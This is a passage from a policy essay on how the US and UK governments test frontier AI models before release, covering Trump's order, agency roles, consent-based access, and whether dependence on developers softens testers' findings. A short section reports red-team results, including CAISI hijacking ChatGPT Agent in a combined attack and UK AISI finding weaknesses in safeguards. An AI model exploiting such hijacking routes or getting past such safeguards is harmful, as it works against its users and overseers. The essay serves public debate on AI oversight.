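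Trump's explicit refusal to create a licensing system is narrow. It means only that that section of the order cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so developers, too, rely on the other side's goodwill. A developer could not sue on the strength of the order alone if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days or were careless with its secrets.

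The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the problem. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so the scheme would also not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

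### The unpublished framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the administration had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the tests measured or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The administration also had not said when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

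Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the official said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The finished document was supposed to spell out how the government would protect a model during the 30 days and which trusted partners would get it next. Developers' consent depends on these terms, and the three companies with most at stake had a chance to shape them before anyone outside could read them. Consulting the companies was sensible, since a voluntary scheme fails if they won't join, but it also leaves room for regulatory capture.

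On 4 August officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only companies that might take part would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Without access to the framework, a company can't tell whether its next model will fall under it.

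There is a fair case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, as UK AISI does with parts of its method. An attacker who read it could learn which abilities the government fears most. That reasoning does not apply to the length of the access period, the confidentiality rules or the criteria for choosing partners.

CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is relevant to the American delays to British access that Byrne had described in July, because a secret rule could limit what UK AISI receives even from a willing developer.

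It is not publicly known whether any developer has put a model through the finished framework. The nearest example came before the framework was ready, when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June instead of launching it openly. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and it had told officials which partners were taking part. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The sequence resembles the order's procedure, with a government review and then a stage for trusted partners, although no framework existed to set a time limit.

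The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that OpenAI's consent meant little so soon after the export controls on Anthropic. Conner calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted launch "bad news", which partly supports Conner's argument. But one restricted launch does not show that the government would have stopped OpenAI if it had refused.

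### How CAISI and the security agencies divide the work

Trump did not mention CAISI in the order. When the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the benchmark and the framework, the officials they must consult include the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. Neither the secretary nor NIST is named among those the NSA director must consult about the determination. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

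On paper, the order and CAISI's published duties divide the work as follows:

| Body | Its part in testing frontier models |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Makes the voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests, including those for biological and chemical risks |
| NSA | Helps build the classified cyber benchmark; its director makes the determination on covered frontier models |
| Treasury | Helps design the benchmark and the framework; leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair |
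| CISA | Helps design the benchmark and the framework; advises the NSA director |
| NIST's director | Advises on the design of the benchmark and the framework |

CAISI's agreements allow it to test models' hacking abilities, including in classified settings, and the NSA measures the same abilities with its own benchmark. A developer with a new model may therefore receive access requests from both agencies. NIST still assigns CAISI to be industry's primary point of contact, but a company worried about being designated has good reason to talk to the NSA first.

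Unlike CAISI, the NSA belongs to a group of agencies that want to use the models it assesses. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Wanting to use the models could make the NSA more careful, because its own systems would be at risk, or more anxious to keep suppliers happy.

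A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised that report, described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. CAISI later posted its assessment of a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the pause was not total. If the Journal's report is right, CAISI's own government told it to pause, so its silence is poor evidence that developers had pressed it to keep quiet.

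Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to two White House officials (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI work alongside it and to publish CAISI's research "to the extent possible". He argued on grounds of competitiveness that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products by publishing its tests of DeepSeek's models.

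By then, several other people were competing to direct the government's work on AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that Fall at CAISI and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, were each holding technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross thought the Treasury under Scott Bessent had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was too slow. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July, three months after taking the job. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by November.

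CAISI retained some work that the order does not cover. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with the institute to measure how much a model helps a novice with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), and the questions stay private. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as having a possible harmful use. The partnership dates from February 2025 and runs under a cooperative research agreement, which lets a government laboratory and a company do joint research.

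In the Associated Press article that ABC News carried in November, two former officials said a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money.

In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The White House confirmed to the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the force but did not respond to specific questions about CAISI.

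## The case for access by consent

Developers gave both countries' testers access to unreleased models without being legally required to, and some of the people behind that arrangement see its record as a reason to keep it. Narayan, the British AI minister, gave the fullest defence of the arrangement in his evidence to the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026, when Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory to rely on the "good graces" of the Americans.

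### Narayan's argument

Narayan wanted Britain to be the best place in the world to assess models before release, and he considered whether to legislate for this a secondary question. He said that, to his knowledge, no country, "certainly outside the United States", had pre-deployment access because a statute required it. He also said Britain was the only country besides the United States whose government could evaluate closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He credited this to "state capacity", meaning a government team good enough that companies work with it. Anyone proposing a different mechanism must therefore show that it would keep the access Britain already has.

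He said a statute might at some point be "a helpful improvement". In August, according to IT Pro's *Reports*, he told Reuters that he would consider regulation if it became the right tool, but that the priority was public safety and not "obsessing only with the mechanism".

The European Union has written powers to evaluate models into its AI Act, but if no government has yet obtained early access by law, the legal route is untested. The lack of examples is then weaker evidence for consent than it seems. Britain's experience does show that capability matters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models and with recruiting top technical staff on less than private-sector pay, and few governments have a team like that. But Britain would still have those people if Parliament passed a law, so comparing Britain with other countries can't show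 that the absence of a statute helped. Narayan said the access came from "capability, not statute", but a country can have both. To make his case, he would have to show why adding a statute would damage the capability.

In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that existing law already made a number of those cases illegal, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). He did not say whether the institute had tested Grok. A legal right to test, without a power to block releases, would not have stopped the images either.

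### What a skilled tester gives developers

A developer has a selfish reason to let a good tester in, because the tester may find flaws before attackers do. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised what the two institutes had found in OpenAI's products by September 2025. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of a session and impersonated the user. CAISI's staff exploited ordinary software flaws and hijacked the agent itself in a combined attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI changed the products and retrained its filters in response.

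Governments also know things that companies can't easily learn. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits them with "deep expertise in national security areas". Britain's security minister claimed in April 2026 that government holds classified intelligence that industry "cannot replicate" (*Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026)). In one example, a partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, produced a classifier, a filter that looks for attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic runs it on real conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* presents this as a blueprint for other developers.

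The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with developers as an exchange. It wrote in September 2025 that the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure.

The evidence is good for cases where both sides want the same thing, such as fixing a hole in a filter. It is weaker for findings that a developer would rather not hear, such as a dangerous ability discovered days before a launch. The exchange explains why consent has worked at all, but it doesn't show that legally required access would work worse. Under a statute, CAISI's staff would have found the same two vulnerabilities, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to fix them.

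### Access that a law might not list

Developers who cooperate willingly can offer things that legislators would not have thought to ask for. OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only versions of its models and the reasoning text of its safety monitor, a system that watches for misuse. Testers also received live signals showing which attacks the filters were catching. Someone drafting a bill in 2023 would have had little reason to mention a safety monitor's reasoning. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that the public never sees, and internal security information.

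The concern about requiring access by law is that developers would hand over only what the law lists. A badly drafted law could have that effect, but Parliament could require developers to provide whatever a test reasonably needs, without listing items, and they would remain free to volunteer more. Voluntary access also has gaps, as Maynard's complaint about GPT-5.5 showed.

### Candour towards a tester that cannot punish

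A developer that shows a tester an unfinished safeguard, or admits that a filter keeps failing, gives the tester evidence that could be used against it. If the tester could fine the company or block the product, the company's lawyers would have good reason to narrow every answer. UK AISI and CAISI can do neither, so a developer's engineers can discuss problems with them much as they would with colleagues. On this view, if the institutes had enforcement powers, they would get more documents, but developers would be less honest with them.

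The evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic wrote that its "voluntary work" with the two institutes began as consultations and grew into "an ongoing partnership" with access at various stages of a model's development, as one would expect if trust grew with experience. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, is equally positive and states that the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements. But these are public announcements by companies with an interest in looking cooperative, and they can't show how much either company would have told a regulator.

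A bigger difficulty is that the argument is against a tester that can punish, and a legal right of access need not include that power. British air accident investigators, for example, can require people to give evidence, but their job is to find causes, not to assign blame. Parliament could give UK AISI a right to test and let a different body impose any penalty for refusing access.

The testers also have ties to officials who can act against a company. UK AISI shares its findings with the national security agencies, and CAISI's parent department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic still commented on the White House's draft testing framework that summer. A developer apparently will keep cooperating with a government that has just acted against it, though outsiders can't tell whether its engineers became more guarded.

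### Agreements that change faster than statutes

Reporters at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked Rishi Sunak why he had settled for a voluntary arrangement. "Legislation takes time, and we need to move faster," he replied, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world says Sunak*. He added that governments need to know exactly what they are legislating for, and that even the people who build AI are "constantly surprised by what it can do". The government made a similar argument to the House of Lords in January 2026, saying that policy had to follow the evidence because nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

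This was a strong argument in 2023, when the institute had only just opened. It was also an argument for testing first and legislating later. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* reports that, in the same answer, Sunak accepted that "binding requirements will likely be necessary" in the end and said that the institute's tests would supply the evidence for them. The institute has now been testing models for three years. Uncertainty about AI's future is still a good reason not to write test methods into law, but a short law could establish the right to test and leave the methods to the institute.

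Flexibility also works in both directions. A developer that can widen a tester's access within days can withdraw it just as fast.

### A country that hosts few developers

Narayan's other main point to the committee was that jurisdiction limits British policy, because none of the three companies is in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". He blamed their absence on 15 years of failure by the British state and technology sector. Britain also has "no statutory ambit" over the capable open-weight models that Chinese developers release, so he thought the country had to prepare its defences as well as assess models. In UK Sovereign AI's *24 months*, another minister made a similar complaint about social media companies, describing negotiations with firms whose "headquarters and lawmakers are an ocean away".

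Supporters of legislation accept much of this. Even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes most developers of the most advanced models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the most recent version of the argument on the BBC on 6 December 2026, when he warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release, comparing this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports both statements.

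Reynolds was worried that British organisations might not have access to the models for their own use, whereas Narayan used "access" in July to mean testers seeing them early. Part of Reynolds's case was also against laws that would slow AI development, but a duty to let UK AISI run its tests alongside the developer's own might delay a launch very little. His worry about access is still reasonable, because a company that dislikes a British rule can launch in Britain late or not at all, and British users would then have to wait for the model or go without it.

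The jurisdiction argument has two weaknesses. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. A law can also apply to products sold in Britain, wherever the developer trained them. Narayan himself told the Commons in May that the government had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, which would be of little use if they covered only British companies.

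Testing before release is harder for Britain to require than the removal of illegal content. Britain could require developers to have a model tested before selling it to British customers, but a developer could launch in the United States first. UK AISI would then be testing a model that attackers elsewhere could already use.

### Whether the threat of a law did the work

Developers may have cooperated partly to show that nobody needed to regulate them. The timing fits this explanation, since Sunak said in 2023 that binding rules were likely, and access improved in the second half of 2024, when the government was still planning an AI bill. If the threat of regulation encouraged cooperation, politicians weaken the arrangement whenever they cite its success as a reason never to legislate. Sunak did this in November 2025, when he told the columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here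 is not to regulate" because companies like OpenAI were "working really well" with researchers in London (Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). Narayan has been more careful and has kept open the possibility of a statute.

The threat of legislation can't fully explain why developers cooperate. They kept sharing models with the institute after the government postponed its bill, and three more developers signed agreements with CAISI under an administration that opposed binding rules.

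OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a single national regime in which the federal government leads the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthens CAISI to do it. A company that cooperated only to keep legislation away would not ask for a national regime. But OpenAI may not take the same position in Britain, because a British law would add another set of rules, whereas a federal law could spare the company a patchwork of state ones.

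### The interruption of September 2026

In July, Narayan called Britain's access "very tenuous" and warned against tampering with it. The access failed within two months, although the mechanism had not changed. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an official said this was "because they're American companies" and that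 the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report in the Telegraph. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), Butcher attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan.

This gives some support to the case for consent. The obstacle came at least partly from Washington, which no British statute binds, and Britain regained access within weeks by negotiating. But in July Narayan had credited the institute's expertise with securing access, and in September the same expertise was not enough to keep it. Restoring access took a minister's diplomacy. Once a model is released, the institute also can't recover the chance to test it beforehand.

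A British law might have changed the companies' calculation. By most accounts, the White House had made a request, which a company with a legal duty to UK AISI would have had grounds to refuse. But the company could also have complied with both governments by delaying its British launch until the Americans had finished, which is the outcome Reynolds fears.

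## The case that reliance on consent softens the tester

Defenders of consent point to how much developers have shared, but critics worry that testers soften their work in return. A tester does this when it changes what it examines, concludes or publishes to stay on good terms with a developer, rather than for accuracy or security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, argues that assessors need cooperative relationships to see future models, so they "may face implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures" that could cost them access.

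### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument has four premises:

1. Testers need access to future models, and before release only developers can give it.
2. A developer can withdraw or reduce that access without breaking any law.
3. A developer is more likely to do so after a tester publishes something that embarrasses it.
4. The tester's staff expect this, and they value future access more than publishing most individual findings.

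The conclusion is that testers sometimes soften findings that they would have published in full if their access had been secure.

Nobody seriously disputes the first two premises, which describe the voluntary agreements in both countries. The claim that developers punish critics is weaker, because most of the evidence comes from outside government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes earlier research that accuses companies of "implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" who demonstrate flaws. Companies' terms of service often prohibit such research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing an account or facing legal action. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) studied six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It found that developers control who gets access and can favour research that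 suits their priorities or threatens their business less.

A government institute is harder to shut out than an academic, because a developer that cut off UK AISI over a critical report would anger ministers who can legislate. By most accounts, the companies involved in the interruption of September 2026 were responding to the White House rather than to an unwelcome finding, so it does not support the premise that developers cut off testers who criticise them.

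Private testers offer a closer parallel. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside their labs. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of this work. In their view, independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely control what evaluators assess and what becomes public. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in strengthening evaluators' position.

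The premise about what staff expect is the hardest to check, because a tester that never clashes with developers may be softening its findings or may have found nothing worth disputing.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made an early and influential version of this case in May 2024, after talking to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation. It argued that the voluntary regime affects the design of tests as well as access to models. Many evaluators told its researchers that current practice suits companies better than it suits the public or regulators. Inside the companies, commercial incentives favour testing for performance and for failures that would damage the company's reputation over testing for problems that might matter more to society.

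This supports only part of the argument about softening, because the incentives it describes apply to companies' own testers. The institute also compared the regime to testing a new drug by standards the manufacturer alone has set. That comparison does not fit UK AISI well, since its staff write their own tests, but it fits better when the developer decides which version of the model they receive.

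The critique warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a tester evaluates one version and the developer sells another. Small changes to a product can override its safety features, so a good result on the tested version may be little evidence that the released one is safe. A tester could insist on repeating its tests on the final version, but it has a reason not to if it worries about losing access to the developer's next model.

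The institute's main complaint was that nobody could block a release. It argued that testing is meaningful only if a regulator can refuse approval. But lacking that power doesn't necessarily make a tester lenient. UK AISI could publish every finding in full and still be unable to stop a launch.

By August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute was proposing five tests for a British AI bill, including one on who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). That question bears on softening because, if developers define the risks, a tester can report its results honestly but have tested for the wrong risks.

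Some critics of the voluntary regime do not think the institute conceals its results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies the lack of legal power as UK AISI's clearest failure, but rates the institute's accountability as "adequate" because it publishes reports and open-source testing software.

### Capture by interest, information and outlook

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 definition of regulatory capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Almost any successful lobbying would meet that definition. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter one, which requires that industry caused an outcome against the public interest through an identifiable mechanism. Under the stricter definition, a developer that shows UK AISI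 a test was faulty, so that the institute drops the result, has influenced the institute but not captured it.

Scholars have described at least three ways in which capture can work:

- **Interest.** George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek out regulation and that governments run it mainly for their benefit, for example by keeping out competitors. Later writers applied the idea to officials' own interests, such as the hope of a job in the industry. For an AI institute, the most obvious interest is access, because its staff can't do their work without it.
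- **Information.** In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that firms can gain control of an agency's decisions by burying it in technical material. AI testers more often have the opposite problem, since developers can withhold what the testers need. Wei and colleagues call selective sharing "information management".
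- **Shared outlook.** James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) describes officials who adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, move in the same circles or look up to them. No one has to offer the officials anything.

Relying on developers for information and sharing their outlook could both make the institutes softer testers. Information is a particular weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that frontier evaluations are costly, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access, which makes independence harder to secure. Testers and developers may also come to share an outlook because they recruit from the same small group of specialists. UK AISI's chief technology officer, for example, came from OpenAI. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported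 concern among campaigners that OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with testing bodies.

Reliance on consent directly causes only one of these pressures, the institute's interest in keeping its access. A legal right to test would ease that pressure, but testers could still hope for jobs at the labs. They might also come to share the developers' outlook more, since better access would give them more time with the developers' engineers.

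Research on capture in AI policy has not established how common it is. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies shape which problems policymakers discuss, and in nine they described companies controlling information. Yet most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but they say their study does not measure the extent of capture. Neither study examined whether government testers soften their findings.

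### Where softening could occur

A tester makes many small decisions between receiving a model and publishing a report, and most of them leave room for softening.

| Decision | What softening would look like | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Staff skip a test that might embarrass the developer, or don't ask for a safeguards-reduced version | The testing period was short and another risk was more urgent |
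| Wording | "The safeguards failed" becomes "there is room for improvement" | The evidence was uncertain |
| Timing | The report appears weeks after the launch, when few people are paying attention | The developer needed time to fix the flaw |
| Publication | The findings go only to the developer and ministers | The details would help an attacker |
| Silence about the developer | Staff don't disclose that they got the model late or not at all | The access terms, or a general policy, keep such details confidential |

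Softening is hardest to detect in the choice of tests, because a test that nobody ran leaves no result to leak. A late or cautious report often has a plausible innocent explanation, so a single one proves little. It would be stronger evidence if an institute wrote more harshly about open-weight models, which it can test without permission, than about equally risky closed models. Reliance on consent would then be a likely cause, though the institute might have other reasons, such as a government's wish to criticise foreign products.

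### A model of the decision to publish

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the pressure could work without any threat from the developer.

Suppose a tester has found something that would embarrass a developer. Access to each new model is worth *v* to the tester. A benefit in the future counts for less than one today, so the tester multiplies the value by a discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, for each release it has to wait. The next release is therefore worth *dv* today, the one after that *d*²*v*, and so on. Added together, all future access is worth:

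*W* = *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv* / (1 − *d*)

Publishing the finding is worth *b*, which includes the benefit to the public and to the tester's reputation. But it also raises the chance of losing access for good by *q*. If future access is worth *W*, the expected loss is *qW*, so the tester publishes only if *b* is greater than *qW*.

Suppose access is worth *v* = 10 to an institute in each period, and the institute discounts future periods by a factor of *d* = 0.9. Continued access is then worth 0.9 × 10 / (1 − 0.9), or 90. If publishing a finding raises the chance of losing access by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 9. The institute would therefore withhold a finding worth 6 to publish, even though the developer would probably not have withdrawn access.

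The result changes if the tester has an alternative. Suppose that testing a model after its release provides 6 of the 10 units of value. A tester without early access now loses only 4 units per release, so *W* falls to 36, the expected loss from publishing falls to 3.6, and the tester publishes. An institute that can learn more as an ordinary customer therefore risks less by being frank.

The model has some less obvious implications:

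- **The tester's belief is enough.** *q* is the risk as the staff see it. They may keep quiet about a developer that would never have retaliated, and by keeping quiet they never find out. A lack of retaliation is therefore poor evidence that testers feel free.
- **Patience makes a tester more cautious.** If *d* is 0.8 instead of 0.9, *W* drops from 90 to 40 and the tester publishes. An institute that plans to test models for decades has more to lose than one that expects to close soon.
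- **The gravest findings still come out.** A finding worth 20 to publish easily exceeds the cost of 9. The model predicts silence about moderately serious problems, which are also the ones outsiders are least likely to discover for themselves.
- **Criticism of the whole industry is cheap.** It gives no single developer much reason to retaliate, so *q* is close to zero. UK AISI's letter to Burnham is an example.

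A tester may be more likely to soften a report than to withhold it. Suppose a watered-down report is worth only 4 but raises the risk of losing access by 3 percentage points. The expected loss from that risk is 2.7, so the report yields a net gain of 1.3. The full report would yield a net loss of 3, and silence would yield neither a gain nor a loss. The tester therefore chooses the watered-down report, and readers cannot tell that a stronger one was possible.

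If the tester privately tells the developer about a flaw and the developer fixes it, publishing adds less, so *b* is smaller. The tester may then stay quiet without harming the public much. Staying quiet does more harm when the developer does not fix the flaw, or when users need to know about a risk that no fix can remove.

The model also leaves out a good deal, including officials' legal duties, their professional pride and their disagreements with one another. Developers may also lose something by shutting out a government tester, which would lower *q*. If *q* were below about 0.067, the tester in the example would publish.

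### How the proposed remedies would change the decision

Each remedy changes a different part of the calculation. The table starts from the example in which the tester stays silent, where *b* is 6 and *qW* is 9.

| Remedy | What it changes | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| A legal right of access | Lowers *q*, because a developer that refuses access breaks the law | If *q* falls to 0.02, *qW* is 1.8 and the tester publishes |
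| Powers to demand documents and testimony | Lower *W*, because the tester would keep part of what it now stands to lose | If documents supply 3 of the 10 units, *qW* is 6.3 and the tester still stays silent |
| Common testing terms | Lower *q*, because a developer that retaliated would visibly break with its rivals | If *q* falls to 0.05, *qW* is 4.5 and the tester publishes |
| A rule, fixed in advance, that the tester must publish | Raises *b*, because silence would break the rule | If *b* rises to 10, it exceeds 9 and the tester publishes |

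These results depend on the numbers. If documents supplied 4 units instead of 3, for example, the loss would fall to 5.4 and the tester would publish. Common terms could also backfire, because if a quarrel with one developer led all of them to leave, the tester would lose far more than access to one company's models.

A developer can also reduce access without withdrawing it. Suppose it responds to a critical report by shortening later tests, so that each is worth 5 instead of 10. The tester then loses 45, half of what it would lose from complete withdrawal. But shortening tests is easier to do quietly than withdrawing access, so the tester might think it twice as likely, with a probability of 0.2. The expected loss is then 9, the same as for complete withdrawal.

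Outsiders would struggle to recognise this kind of retaliation. UK AISI had only a short time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and although nothing suggests that Anthropic meant this as a punishment, a punishment would have looked the same. A statute that guaranteed access but did not specify the testing time, model version or tools would still let the developer apply this pressure.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins. This makes it harder for a developer to restrict access during the current test or to stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. But unless the agreement covers future models, the tester still has to worry about losing access to the next one.

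### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in India gives stronger evidence that dependence on a firm can distort a tester's reports. In Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution have to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who took measurements and sent them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some factories and compare the results (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

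The old system had safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that auditors were skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

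- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the engineers' checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention.

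The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the old rules caused much of the false reporting, and that the regulator did not need to find more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The fall in air pollution was not statistically significant, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. A few very high readings at factories under the old rules accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and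 0.14 standard deviations.

The comparison with AI institutes is only partial, because the experiment changed who chose and paid the auditor, not who granted entry. Factories in Gujarat already had to submit to audits, and the regulator could close those that refused. Auditors still filed false reports, because the factories controlled their future business. By contrast, taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, but developers decide whether to let them in. Like the auditors, the institutes need a firm's goodwill to get the next job.

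The experiment also can't show which of its four parts had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but Duflo and colleagues did not test it separately. They warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

Two differences make the approach harder to copy in AI. First, engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and repeat the measurement. No independent team routinely repeats UK AISI's tests on an unreleased model, although the joint British and American tests came close. Second, the Gujarat regulator could act on an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten. Factories presumably cleaned up because honest reports could now cost them money. UK AISI cannot impose penalties. Some reformers want to use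 pooled fees and assigned testers for private AI evaluators, but this would not by itself give a government institute access to a developer's unreleased models.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Bank supervision is the main counterexample to the idea that a legal right of access makes a tester independent. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York can examine the banks it supervises and demand their data. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, to help the New York Fed learn from the financial crisis. Beim spent the summer working with eight of the New York Fed's senior vice presidents.

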